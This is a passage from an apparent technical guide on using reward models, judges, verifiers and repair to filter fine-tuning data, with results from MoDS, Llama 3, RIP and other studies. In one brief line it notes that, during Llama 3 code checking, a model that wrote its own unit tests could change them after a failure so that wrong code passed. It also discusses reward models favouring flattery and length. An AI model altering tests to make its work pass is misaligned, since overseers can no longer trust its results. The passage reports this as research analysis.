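Comparing fifty examples from just above the cutoff with fifty from just below it shows whether the score still tracks quality at that point. If the two groups look equally good, the cutoff probably discards too many examples. A sample from the top of the ranking shows what kind of answer the reward model scores highest.

*MoDS* (Du, Zong and Zhang, 2023) includes a few scored examples from an early filter of this kind. A clear one-sentence definition of economics scored 6.44. An answer to "Assign this task to the design team" that said the design team had been assigned the task scored −0.006. An answer that gave 2³ + 3² as 11 instead of 17 scored −3.09. With the threshold at 0, the filter keeps the definition and drops the other two.

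The reward model may have given "11" a low score because it is a bare number, rather than because it is wrong. A developer can test this by changing the answer to "17", which is correct, and scoring it again. If the score hardly changes, the filter is removing short answers, including correct ones.

Some filters do much better than the one assumed for the invented pool. *3DCodeFactory* (2026) uses a rubric to filter training data for agents that build 3D scenes by writing code, grading each recorded attempt. Measured against human reviewers' verdicts in a double-blind check, the filter rejected defective attempts with 87.2 per cent precision and 91.1 per cent recall. Training on filtered attempts raised a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on one of the project's benchmarks from 53.0 to 70.1, while training on randomly chosen unfiltered attempts raised it to 63.9. Defects in a 3D scene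 are probably easier to spot than a false date in a fluent paragraph, so filters may not do as well on chat data.

### Llama 3 and the use of two scorers

For Llama 3 in 2024, Meta filtered examples with two scorers. The first was a reward model, and examples with scores in the top quarter counted as high quality. The second was a version of Llama 3 prompted to grade each example. It graded general English examples on a three-point scale covering accuracy, instruction following, and tone and presentation, and coding examples on a two-point scale covering bugs and the user's intention. Only examples with full marks counted as high quality on this second measure. The two scorers often gave different results, and Meta kept every example rated high quality by either scorer.

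This rule keeps every example that either scorer approves. A stricter rule would keep only the examples that both approve, which can be a much smaller set. If the judge gave full marks to 40 per cent of a pool, and the reward model's top quarter were independent of those marks, the first rule would keep 55 per cent of the pool and the second 10 per cent.

To work out the effect on the invented pool, we assume that a second scorer has the same removal rates as the reward model at k = 80 per cent, and that the two make mistakes independently within each kind of example.

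| Rule | Bad removed | Good removed | Precision | Recall | Bad share of what is left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 6,100 | 13,900 | 30.5% | 61.0% | 4.9% |
| Keep the intersection | 7,570 | 25,653 | 22.8% | 75.7% | 3.6% |
| Keep the union | 4,630 | 2,147 | 68.3% | 46.3% | 5.8% |

Keeping the intersection removes more of the bad examples but also discards more than a quarter of the good ones. Keeping the union discards very few good examples but leaves over half of the bad ones. Neither rule removes many flattering examples, because neither scorer can detect flattery. Even the intersection removes only 190 of the 1,000. A second scorer is useful only to the extent that its errors differ from the first one's; if both made exactly the same mistakes, all three rows would be identical.

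Meta chose the union because it gave the best recall on an internal test set. Recall here must mean the share of good examples kept, not the share of bad examples removed as in the table, because a union never removes more than either scorer alone. The choice makes sense when each scorer is strict. Keeping only one scorer's top quarter discards 75 per cent of the pool, most of which was probably usable, and adding the second scorer's top quarter recovers some of it. Meta did not publish how often the scorers disagreed or compare models trained on the union with models trained on either set alone.

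### Selecting a few thousand examples with MoDS

Du and colleagues combined a reward filter with two further steps to shrink a pool by far more than 80 per cent. They started with 214,526 examples from six public datasets and kept only those that a small open reward model from the OpenAssistant project scored above 1. The first further step chose 1,000 of these with instructions as different from one another as possible, by repeatedly adding the instruction farthest from those already chosen.

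In the third step, they fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on those 1,000 examples, had it answer all the instructions that had passed the reward filter, and scored its answers with the same reward model. They took a score below −1 to mean that the model still needed help with that kind of instruction. They chose 3,000 varied examples from this low-scoring group, added them to the first 1,000, and fine-tuned the original Llama 2 model on the combined set. A low reward score therefore counted against an example when it was for the dataset's answer, but in the example's favor when it was for the model's own answer.

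Language models rated the model trained on 4,000 examples above one trained on the whole pool. The same selection procedure picked 1,000 of the 52,002 examples in Alpaca. On 1,030 test instructions, GPT-4 rated the model trained on those 1,000 examples better than one trained on all of Alpaca 589 times and worse 186 times, with ties on the rest.

Du and colleagues never removed the reward filter, so these results do not show that it helped. To test the second step, they chose at random from the examples that had passed the filter. To test the third, they used all 4,000 examples from the second step. Both changes made the model worse, so the gains could come entirely from variety and from matching the data to the model.

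### Filtering instructions by their worst answer

Some bad examples have an instruction that nobody could answer well, such as a fragment of a film script with no question attached. In *R.I.P*, Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) look for such instructions by sampling many answers to each instruction. Their method, RIP, is based on the assumption that an unclear instruction produces answers that vary widely in quality, including some very poor ones.

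For each of 20,000 instructions that real users had typed into a chatbot, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model wrote 64 answers and a reward model scored them. The best became the "chosen" answer and the worst the "rejected" one. The method keeps an instruction if it passes three tests:

- the rejected answer's score is above the median for all rejected answers;
- the rejected answer is longer than the median;
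- the gap between the chosen and rejected scores is below the median.

If the three tests were unrelated, about 2,500 instructions would pass. In fact 4,538 did, so the tests partly measure the same thing.

Yu and colleagues then trained models by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. The first column of results below shows the percentage of comparisons won on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for answer length. The other two columns show scores on benchmarks of difficult user requests.

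| Model and training data | Instructions | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, before DPO | – | 20.9 | 21.3 | 33.1 |
| Llama 8B, unfiltered | 20,000 | 48.4 | 37.9 | 41.5 |
| Llama 8B, RIP | 4,538 | 57.8 | 43.1 | 45.6 |
| Llama 70B, before DPO | – | 38.9 | 67.5 | 52.8 |
| Llama 70B, unfiltered | 40,000 | 54.3 | 70.5 | 55.3 |
| Llama 70B, RIP | 17,725 | 67.7 | 82.9 | 58.8 |

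The filter seems to find poor instructions. The share of instructions that two large language models both rated low quality fell from 22.9 per cent before filtering to 8.9 per cent after it. Filtering by the rejected answer's score alone reduced the share to 10.4 per cent, whereas filtering by the gap alone reduced it only to 17.7 per cent. RIP also removed every instruction that the researchers had flagged as unsafe, about 12 per cent of the original set. A developer who wants the model to learn to refuse such requests would need to put some of them back.

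The results may not carry over to SFT. DPO trains on the rejected answer as well as the chosen one, so part of the gain could come from better rejected answers, which SFT never uses. The method also doesn't measure the quality of the answers already in an SFT dataset, because it scores newly generated ones. For SFT, it is best used to check instructions, alongside a separate check on answers.

### Reward models in recent model reports

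Several reports from 2025 and 2026 describe how developers filtered their SFT data, though too few to show what is typical. In *Llama-Nemotron* (2025), Nvidia has a model write several answers to each general request and uses a 70-billion-parameter reward model to select among them. Nvidia also filters the shorter answers, which contain no written-out reasoning, either against known correct answers or with reward models. Meta had earlier used a reward model to select answers for Llama 3, typically sampling 10 to 30 for each instruction and keeping the one with the highest score.

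Choosing among answers to one instruction avoids comparing different instructions. It also replaces a poor answer instead of discarding the whole example, so the mix of tasks stays the same. But it needs a model that can write at least one good answer, and it cannot repair a bad instruction.

Other recent reports describe different tools for filtering a whole pool. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes checking whether a program can verify the final answer to each reasoning problem. For all other data, an LLM judge scores helpfulness and safety, and the developers drop low-scoring examples. The filtering steps in *Step 3.5 Flash* and *Nemotron 3 Nano* use rules and specialised detectors, with no general reward score.

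## What a reward-model filter gets wrong and how to correct it

Reward models learn from comparisons, so any feature that preferred answers tend to share can raise a score, even if it doesn't improve quality. Filtering by these scores favors answers with that feature, and SFT then trains the model to reproduce it. Reward models also give high scores to some fluent but false answers. Strict filters remove many hard prompts because their answers contain more mistakes.

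### Preference for length

In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained a standard Bradley–Terry reward model and measured a correlation of 0.533 between its scores and answer length on a benchmark. The preferred examples in its training data averaged 623 tokens and the rejected ones 707, so average length in the training data does not explain the correlation. Part of the correlation may reflect real differences in quality, since a thorough answer often needs more words.

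To separate length from quality, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, 2025) had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature, then rewrite them again to remove it. Because both versions carried traces of rewriting, they differed mainly in that feature. Reward models scored the wordier version higher in 60.1 per cent of pairs. People also judged the same kinds of pairs, which varied in length, use of lists, jargon, flattery or vagueness, and the models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4 per cent of cases.

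The bias toward longer answers is sometimes mild. In *PIKA* (2025), a reward model chose among five answers to each of 5,000 instructions. It picked the longest answer 30.8 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent expected by chance, and its scores correlated with length at 0.31.

Reward models can also be biased against length. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, had five reward models compare a wrong answer to a mathematics question with a correct one that was either concise or padded to nearly three times the length. The oldest model, from the OpenAssistant project that also supplied the MoDS filter, favoured padding. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, more often ranked the wrong answer above the correct one when the correct one was padded. A developer therefore has to measure the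 direction of the bias as well as its size.

The simplest check is to compare answer lengths before and after filtering. Suppose the invented pool of 100,000 examples has the answer lengths below, and the developer filters it to 80 per cent in two ways, once by ranking all the examples together and once by ranking each length band separately.

| Length band | Mean tokens | Before | Kept, one ranking | Kept, ranked within bands |
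|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 50 | 30,000 | 18,000 | 24,000 |
| Medium | 200 | 40,000 | 34,000 | 32,000 |
| Long | 500 | 30,000 | 28,000 | 24,000 |
| Mean length of the set | | 245 | 271 | 245 |

Filtering by the single ranking removes 40 per cent of the short answers but only 7 per cent of the long ones, which raises the mean answer length by 11 per cent. If training sums the loss over tokens, the long answers' share of the loss terms also rises, from 61 to 65 per cent.

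Ranking within bands restores the original mean, but that isn't always the right target. If the audit suggests that 4,800 short, 3,200 medium and 2,000 long answers are bad, the filter should remove more from the short band. Removing twice the estimated number of bad examples from each band would still drop 20,000 in all, and the mean would rise to 259. The bands also work better within one kind of task, since a one-word answer may be ideal for a multiple-choice question and useless for an essay request.

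*H-MSAE* (2026) uses a version of this idea. It splits the pool into bands by conversation length and gives each band a quota, with a setting that controls how much larger the quotas are for longer bands. It does this because DEITA, an automatic quality scorer, can give shorter examples higher scores. Selection methods differ widely in the length of the answers they select. *Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence* (2026) compares sets of 10,000 examples chosen by several methods, and the mean answer length ranges from 115 to 317 tokens.

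Selected and rejected examples can differ in average length even when total length didn't cause the selection. *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection* (2026) examines selectors that favour text to which a model assigns high probability. The reasoning answers they kept averaged 9,800 tokens, and those they left out averaged 15,400, yet longer answers had higher average log-probabilities. The main cause of the selection was the length of the reasoning steps, so grouping answers by total length would have missed it.

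### Formatting, flattery and familiar style

A reward model can learn a preference for formatting from very little data. Li, Cheng and colleagues added misleading pairs to a preference dataset. In 0.7 per cent of all pairs, the label favoured an answer in bold over the same answer in plain type, and in 1.4 per cent it favoured a list. The resulting reward model preferred bold versions 89.0 per cent of the time and lists 92.5 per cent. A model trained without those pairs preferred bold versions 49.0 per cent of the time and lists 52.5 per cent.

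A reward model can be right to prefer a list. The reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested chose the list version in 89.5 per cent of pairs, but they disagreed with the human majority in only about 15 per cent, because people often liked the lists too. To see how much formatting affects scores in a particular pool, a developer can strip the bold type and list markers from a few hundred answers, leaving code and tables intact, and score them again. If many answers cross the cutoff, the developer can rank the whole pool by text stripped the same way and train on the original text.

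Flattery is harder to correct. Fein and colleagues added a wrong suggestion from the user to questions that each reward model could answer correctly. The five models then favoured the wrong suggestion in 24 to 63 per cent of cases. Adding an LLM judge may not help, because the judges in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* preferred flattering answers 75 to 85 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent for people. In the invented pool, the reward filter removes so few flattering examples that their share rises from 1.0 to 1.1 per cent.

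The experiment suggests a way to check individual examples in which the user states an opinion. The developer can remove the opinion and score the same answer again. A large drop in the score suggests that the answer scored well because it agreed with the user. This check detects only flattery that is visible in a single example, so it misses harmful habits that become visible only across many examples.

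Reward models also give lower scores to answers that express doubt. When Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of correct answers, the models' accuracy at choosing them over wrong answers fell by 22.6 per cent on average. A filter with this bias would discard answers that are honest about uncertainty and keep confident guesses. Counting common hedging phrases in the data before and after filtering would show the change.

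Reward models favour the style of some language models over others. Fein and colleagues measured how typical each of 4,800 answers was of each of ten language models, and compared this with the answer's reward score. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value, but reached 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative, for individual language models. If several models wrote the pool, the developer should compare the share of each model's output that survives the filter with the error rate that the audit found for that model.

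### How corrections can fail

The simplest correction for length subtracts a penalty from the score:

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) − α · length(y).

With α = 0.001 per character, an extra 1,000 characters lower the score by one point. A more flexible method estimates the typical score at each length and subtracts it. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) compares both methods with its own, which finds the neurons whose activity most closely follows length, bold type and three other features, and fixes them at their median values. The table shows how often one reward model picked the better of two answers.

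| Correction | Better answer has more styling | Better answer is plainer | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.4% | 49.8% | 71.3% |
| Length penalty | 82.4% | 59.6% | 73.0% |
| Subtracting the typical score | 59.6% | 80.1% | 71.3% |
| Fixing neurons | 89.0% | 49.0% | 71.2% |

Subtracting the typical score mostly replaced a bias towards styled answers with a bias towards plain ones. Fixing neurons didn't create the opposite bias, but it barely changed this model. Corrections during reward-model training can have similar side effects. *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) balances the training pairs by length and adds a length penalty to the loss, to keep length bias out of the selected data. But *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) found that ODIN, an earlier correction, mainly shifted the preference from long answers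 to medium ones.

Correcting one bias can also strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model by reinforcement learning, which reinforces the model's answers that get high reward scores. With a length penalty, answers shrank from 204 to 170 tokens as intended, but the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, fell from 56 to 41 per cent. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy unchanged. This is probably because hedging takes words, so penalising length discourages it, and the reward model already gave confident answers higher scores.

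A filter only chooses from existing answers, whereas reinforcement learning keeps producing new ones that exploit the score. The effect is therefore probably weaker on SFT data, but the features are linked in that data too. Lamparth and colleagues studied 14,375 answers to people whom other Reddit users judged to be in the wrong. Answers that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than those that did not, after adjusting for the model and the prompt. In a pool with the same pattern, a length penalty would favour the flattering answers.

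The measured bias also depends on which answers a developer compares. When Lamparth and colleagues retested the method that subtracts the typical score, it cut the average correlation between length and reward across all answers from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same instruction, four of the five reward models now tended to score shorter answers higher, and in three of them this bias was larger than the original one. The correlation across all answers is the relevant one for ranking a whole pool, but it can mislead a developer choosing among several answers to one instruction.

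Lamparth and colleagues also surveyed 30 published works on such corrections and found none with enough evidence that it had removed a bias without moving it elsewhere. They recommend tracking at least length, confidence and flattery after any correction. This is easier for a filter than for reinforcement learning, because the developer can inspect the examples it keeps before training.

### Fluent factual errors

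Shinoda and colleagues give an example of style outweighing truth in a reward model's scores. One answer to "Why do leaves change color in autumn?" has several paragraphs and bold type, but says a made-up "autumn hormone" turns leaves red. The other correctly explains in two sentences that chlorophyll fades and other pigments become visible. The reward model scored the false answer higher, at −3.031 against −3.047. Fixing its neurons reversed the order, with the false answer at −3.125 and the true one at −3.063.

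This helps when choosing between the two answers, but it would rarely help a filter, because the scores are so close that both answers would usually fall on the same side of the cutoff. Removing the reward model's bias towards style also does not enable the filter to check whether the hormone exists, which requires information from outside the answer.

If the correct result is known, a program called a **verifier** can compare it with the answer's final result. This catches the answer that gives 2³ + 3² as 11, however confidently it is written. It misses a faulty derivation that happens to reach the right number, and it repeats any error in the answer key.

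Code can be checked by running it. For Llama 3, Meta checked generated programs with a parser and a linter, which find syntax errors and suspicious constructions, and then ran unit tests, which compare a program's output with the expected output. The model received the error messages and tried again. About 20 per cent of solutions were wrong at first but passed after corrections. However, the model had also written the tests and could change them after a failure instead of fixing the code, so a wrong program could still pass.

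**Retrieval.** To check factual claims, software can search a trusted collection and give the relevant passages to an LLM judge. If a passage lists George Eliot as the author of *Middlemarch*, the judge can reject the answer that credits Charlotte Brontë without remembering who wrote the book. Retrieval fails when the collection is outdated or does not cover the claim, and a missing passage is not evidence that a claim is false.

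Even a fairly accurate fact-checker can produce mostly false alarms. After the reward filter, the invented pool has 2,100 false answers and 76,100 good ones. Suppose the checker flags 60 per cent of the false answers and 5 per cent of the good ones. It then flags 1,260 false answers and 3,805 good ones, so only about a quarter of the flags are correct. Checking the flagged answers again or repairing them makes more sense here than deleting them immediately.

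Fact-checking may also favour vague answers, since an answer with no specific claims can't fail the check. Reward models already have this weakness. When Bharadwaj and colleagues compared vague with specific answers, the models disagreed with the human majority more than half the time. A developer who adds a fact-checker should therefore compare how specific the answers are before and after it runs.

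### Losing the hard prompts

Meta ran into this problem when filtering code for Llama 3. Many answers mixed text with code fragments that could not run on their own, so tests were of limited use. Earlier versions of Llama 3 scored each answer instead, with one point for correctness and one for style. Meta kept only answers that earned both points, and the model's benchmark results got worse. The filter had disproportionately removed examples with challenging prompts.

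A model makes more mistakes on hard problems, so fewer of its answers to them pass the filter, and deleting an answer also deletes its prompt. Suppose a pool has 800 easy coding prompts, whose answers pass 90 per cent of the time, and 200 hard ones, whose answers pass 40 per cent of the time. The filter keeps 720 easy examples and 80 hard ones, so the share of hard examples falls from 20 to 10 per cent. Each deletion may be justified on its own, but together they mean the model is trained mainly on problems it could already solve.

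To detect this, the developer needs a measure of difficulty that does not depend on the answer's quality. Meta used two for its wider SFT data. Llama 3 rated the difficulty of each conversation on a three-point scale and tagged the separate intentions in each prompt, on the assumption that more intentions make a harder task. The developer can then compare the share of each difficulty level before and after filtering to see what the filter removed. An average benchmark score can hide the loss. In *ZGCM-1* (2026), for example, the strictest filter raised the average over six benchmarks but lowered a coding score.

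One remedy is to rank examples separately within each difficulty level, though this keeps some flawed answers to hard prompts. Another is to sample more answers. If each attempt at a hard prompt has an independent 40 per cent chance of passing, there is an 87 per cent chance that at least one of four attempts will pass. In practice a model often repeats its mistakes, so the gain will be smaller.

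Meta revised the answers to some of the most challenging coding examples until they met the judge's criteria. This kept the strict standard without losing the prompts. Meta reports that this balance of quality and difficulty gave the best benchmark performance, but it gives no figures for either the drop or the recovery.

### Repairing answers instead of deleting them

*RobustFT* is an early method that combines detection with repair. Luo, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *RobustFT*, worked with question-answering datasets to which they had added wrong answers. The method has four steps:

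1. The model answers each question directly, then again after alternating between reasoning and reviewing its reasoning.
2. A checker compares both answers with the one in the dataset. If they agree, the example counts as clean.
3. For each remaining question, the model answers again with a few similar clean examples as a guide. A reviewer, also a language model, combines this answer with the earlier reasoned one.
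4. The half of the repaired examples in which the model is most confident, measured by its average loss per token, joins the clean examples for training.

The table gives accuracy on MMLU for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters.

| Method | 30% wrong answers | 50% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 65.3 | 65.3 | 65.3 |
| Ordinary SFT | 59.5 | 47.5 | 37.3 |
| *RobustFT* | 68.2 | 68.0 | 67.6 |
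| Without the checker | 65.3 | 65.0 | 64.9 |
| Without the confidence selection | 65.7 | 65.1 | 64.6 |

Training on every repaired answer removed almost all the gain over the model before fine-tuning, so the repairs needed filtering too. Removing the reviewer had much less effect, with accuracy still at 68.0 per cent at 30 per cent noise. Simply asking the model to pick out the bad examples gave 59.1 per cent, slightly below ordinary SFT.

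The method handles hard examples badly. If a dataset's answer is correct but the model cannot produce it, the checker treats the example as suspect, and the repair may replace the right answer with a wrong one. Selecting by confidence then favours questions that are easy for the model. Accuracy barely changes as the share of wrong answers rises from 30 to 70 per cent, probably because the model is learning largely from answers it could already produce. This protects it from noise but limits how much it can learn from the data.

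A stronger teacher model can overcome this limit. *ZGCM-1* describes an open 7-billion-parameter model whose developers rebuilt 201,000 reasoning examples that had valuable questions but poor reasoning. The examples were for mid-training, a stage between general pretraining and SFT. The team extracted each question so that it stood alone, had teacher models reconstruct or improve the reasoning, and readmitted the result only after further checks for format, completeness, duplication, suitability for training, and leaked templates or source text. None of these checks directly tests whether the new answer is correct.

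The team rebuilt only 0.6 per cent of the collection's reasoning examples. Simple rules were enough for 34.7 million of the roughly 35 million. The rebuilt examples are too few to tell from the finished model's benchmark scores whether the repairs helped.

### When repair is worth its cost

Repair makes most sense when the instruction is good and hard to replace, and the new answer can be checked reliably. A difficult programming task with independent tests is a good candidate, as is a real user's question in a language with little training data. If the pool has thousands of similar examples with good answers, deleting the bad one takes less work and loses almost nothing. A fragment with no clear request needs a new instruction before anyone can repair the answer.

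The cost depends on how many attempts fail:

cost per usable repair = (cost of one rewrite + cost of one check) ÷ share of rewrites that pass.

If a rewrite costs 2 cents, a check costs 1 cent and 40 per cent of rewrites pass, each usable repair costs 7.5 cents. If a new example that teaches the same thing costs less, the developer should buy that instead. Hard prompts have low pass rates, so they are expensive to repair, but a filter also removes them most often.

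Repeated rewriting also gives a wrong answer more chances to get through. Suppose the teacher cannot solve a problem and the judge accepts 10 per cent of its wrong answers. The chance of a false acceptance rises from 10 per cent after one attempt to 41 per cent after up to five independent attempts. Revising until a judge approves also selects for other traits the judge scores highly, including confidence and flattery. A different judge, or preferably an independent test, should make the final check.

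The teacher also adds its own style. If one model rewrites answers from twenty sources, the answers will begin to sound alike, and a reward model biased toward that style may score them above equally good originals. The developer should therefore label repaired examples as a separate source, check a sample by hand, and compare the sample's error rate with that of the answers it replaced.

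## Testing a filtered set against a random one

Only training runs can show whether filtering or repairing the data improves the model, and the result depends on the baseline used for comparison.

### What to compare the filtered set with

Researchers usually compare a filtered set with the full pool, which matters in practice because a developer who gets a better model from the full pool has no reason to filter. But a tie is weak evidence for the filter. Many pools are so repetitive that a model loses little when examples are removed at random, so a tie may show only that some of the data was redundant. In *From Instance Selection to Fixed-Pool Data Recipe Search for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), random subsets gave average reasoning scores within 1.2 points of the full pool's on all three base models.

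A better comparison is the random baseline, a model trained on a random subset of the same size as the filtered set. If the model trained on the filtered set performs better, the choice of examples made a difference, not just their number.

Even so, a filter can beat the random baseline without telling good examples from bad ones. Take the earlier pool of 100,000 examples, in which source A is 2 per cent bad and source B, a fifth of the pool, is 42 per cent bad. Suppose a filter gives low scores to B's style and removes half of B regardless of quality. The remaining 90,000 examples are 6.4 per cent bad, so they will probably beat a random 90,000. The developer could have removed half of B after the audit without using a filter.

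A random subset can control for the mix of sources in two ways. A balanced subset takes the same number of examples from each source. A matched subset takes as many from each source as the filter kept, so any remaining advantage of the filtered set must come from which examples the filter chose within each source. Balancing is more common but can backfire, as it would with A and B, where 22 per cent of an equal draw would be bad.

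*PRIOR* (2026), which studies training on recorded tool use, compares its selected set with a random control that has the same number of examples in each of three task groups, the same number of answer tokens and the same number of training steps. Matching tokens is important when a reward model does the filtering, because such filters often keep longer answers, which provide more training text per example.

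The last comparison uses equal compute for both sets. One pass over 80,000 examples takes a fifth fewer training steps than one pass over 100,000, so it helps to compare the sets at equal steps as well as at equal passes. Scoring the pool also takes compute, which the developer could have used to train on more random examples.

### How many runs each comparison needs

Two runs on identical data can give different scores, because the random seed sets the order of the examples and the starting values of any new weights. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, trained one configuration three times with different seeds. The model scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on a Greek reasoning test, a range of 7.7 points and a standard deviation of 4.4. The differences they had been attributing to better data were all smaller than that range. One of their selection methods,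 which scored the structure of the reasoning, was no better than a random draw of the same size.

If σ is the standard deviation between runs and Δ the true difference between two datasets, a developer who wants a 90 per cent chance of detecting Δ at the 5 per cent significance level needs about

n = 2 × ((1.96 + 1.28) × σ / Δ)²

runs on each dataset. With σ at 4.4, a difference of 3.2 points takes 40 runs.

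Averages over several benchmarks usually vary less than scores on a single one. *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale* (Xia, Yu and colleagues, 2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 model on five random subsets of one pool, and the model's average scores had a standard deviation of 0.8 points. With that much variation, four runs on each dataset are enough to detect a difference of 2 points, but detecting a difference of 1 point takes 14.

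### The early case for small selected sets

Two projects from 2023 made small selected datasets popular. LIMA used about 1,000 hand-picked examples. According to the summary in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (Ivison, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), users preferred the resulting model to models trained on noisier datasets ten times as large. AlpaGasus automated the selection by having ChatGPT rate the examples in Alpaca and keeping those that scored above a threshold. The model trained on them outperformed one trained on the whole dataset.

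LIMA is evidence for careful human curation, which can improve quality, variety and style at once, but it doesn't show that an automatic score can do the same. AlpaGasus used an automatic score, but a coarse one. *Rethinking Data Selection for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2024) reports that when the same 0-to-5 ratings were applied to WizardLM, another dataset written by a language model, only 172 examples scored 5. To reach a target of 4,200, the researchers drew the other 4,028, or 96 per cent of the "top" examples, at random from those that scored 4.5.

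In the same work, a subset of 1,000 Alpaca examples chosen to be as different from one another as possible lost to both random examples and the longest ones, with winning scores of 0.86 and 0.46, where 1 is a tie. Any selection method evaluated by a judge that favors long answers should therefore have to beat selection by length as well as random selection.

### Selecting from millions of examples

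Early tests typically chose a few thousand examples from pools of 50,000 to 200,000. Ivison and colleagues tested whether selection still works at the scale of widely used chat models. They rebuilt the pool behind Tülu 2, the predecessor of Tülu 3, from its original sources without downsampling any of them. The rebuilt pool has 5.8 million examples, 94 per cent of them from two collections, Open Orca and FLAN.

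The researchers used each method to choose 10,000 examples for each of seven tasks, once from the whole pool and once from a sample of 200,000. The tasks were academic knowledge, grade-school mathematics, difficult reasoning, questions in several languages, programming, questions about a passage, and general chat. The researchers then trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on each selection.

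- **Perplexity** selection ranks examples by the base model's loss on them. One version takes the examples with the highest loss, and another takes those in the middle of the range.
- **IFD** (instruction-following difficulty) divides the loss on the answer given the instruction by the loss on the answer alone. If the two losses are 1.0 and 2.0, the ratio is 0.5, so the instruction made the answer much easier to predict. The method keeps the examples with the highest ratios, where the instruction helped least. An answer that has little to do with its instruction can also have a high ratio.
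- **RDS+** turns each example into a vector by averaging the model's internal states over its tokens, with more weight on later tokens. It then keeps the pool examples most similar to a small set of examples from the target task.

The table shows average scores over the seven tasks. The random scores are means of three runs, each with a new random sample, and the others come from single runs. The two embedding methods work like RDS+ but take their vectors from separate models, and LESS compares gradients.

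| Method | Chosen from 200,000 | Chosen from 5.8 million |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 40.9 | 40.7 |
| Random, balanced by source | 42.2 | 41.1 |
| Highest perplexity | 34.2 | 30.4 |
| Middle perplexity | 39.4 | 38.9 |
| IFD | 38.7 | 35.8 |
| Embeddings (NV-Embed) | 42.7 | 41.6 |
| Embeddings (GTR) | 42.1 | 46.4 |
| LESS | 44.2 | not run |
| RDS+ | 46.4 | 50.5 |

IFD and both kinds of perplexity selection did worse on the larger pool, even though it contains more good examples. This is probably because 10,000 examples are the top 5 per cent of the smaller pool but only the top 0.17 per cent of the larger one, and many of the most extreme scores belong to broken or odd text.

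The averages also hide large differences between tasks. With the large pool, IFD scored 44.6 on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval, and balanced random selection scored 29.0. On questions about a passage, IFD scored 46.6 and random selection scored 78.0. IFD tends to select examples from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and training on such data raises AlpacaEval scores. A developer who used only AlpacaEval would have concluded that IFD was much better than random selection.

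In a second experiment, each method selected a single set of 326,000 examples for all seven tasks. Random selection averaged 44.5, balanced random selection 47.5 and RDS+ 50.9, while Tülu 2's human-curated mix of the same size averaged 49.5. Balancing the sources gained 3.0 points over random selection without scoring any examples, almost as much as the further 3.4 points gained by RDS+.

The study tested methods that measure loss, similarity or gradients, but no reward model. None of these measures shows directly whether an answer is good. RDS+ also starts with examples of the test tasks, which a general quality filter doesn't have. Ivison and colleagues checked how much this mattered by replacing those examples with difficult user requests from Arena-Hard, a chat benchmark. The average hardly changed, at 50.4. But when they repeated this with the Tülu 3 pool and a newer Llama model, the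 average was 67.3, compared with 76.1 for ordinary RDS+ and 74.7 for balanced random selection. The study is good evidence against selecting by high loss or IFD, and for using examples of the target task when they are available. It doesn't settle whether a reward-model filter beats a random subset.

### Variety and quality scores

In a replication published at EMNLP 2025, Xia and colleagues tested six methods on two other large pools. OpenHermes 2.5 has over a million examples from 16 sources, and the English part of WildChat has about 440,000 conversations with ChatGPT. They used each method to choose 10,000 examples for training Qwen2 and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model.

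On OpenHermes, Qwen2's average score ranged from 57.0 to 59.3 with the five random subsets and from 54.0 to 59.6 with the six selection methods. Only one method, which favours variety, scored above the best random subset. No method was significantly better than random on either pool, but the significance test combined scores from tasks as different as mathematics and instruction following, so it could easily have missed a small improvement.

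To test the value of variety, Xia and colleagues sorted OpenHermes into clusters of similar examples and took the highest-scoring examples from each cluster. This raised the average in six of eight comparisons. The largest gain, from 47.6 to 52.5 with Llama 3, was for a method that picks the examples with the highest loss. Xia and colleagues conclude that diversity matters more than quality, but none of the eight clustered selections beat the average of the random subsets. Clustering therefore mostly recovered performance that had been lost by selecting on scores.

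The study also measures "quality" more narrowly than by how good an answer is. Three of its four quality methods use loss or gradients. The fourth, SelectIT, is closer to an LLM judge because the model rates each example from 1 to 5. SelectIT's subsets averaged 58.0 with Qwen2 and 51.8 with Llama 3, compared with 58.1 and 53.0 for the random subsets. Xia and colleagues left out stronger external judges and reward models because of their cost.

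Why random selection does so well is the subject of Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026), in *Rethinking Data Selection*. They compared it with five scores that favour difficult examples, and random selection was often the best method. Their explanation is coverage, meaning how closely a subset resembles the whole pool. They measured it by sorting the pool into clusters and comparing each cluster's share of the pool, P, with its share of the subset, Q:

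The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) between two distributions P and Q is ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), where M = (P + Q) / 2 and KL(P ‖ M) = Σ P log(P / M).

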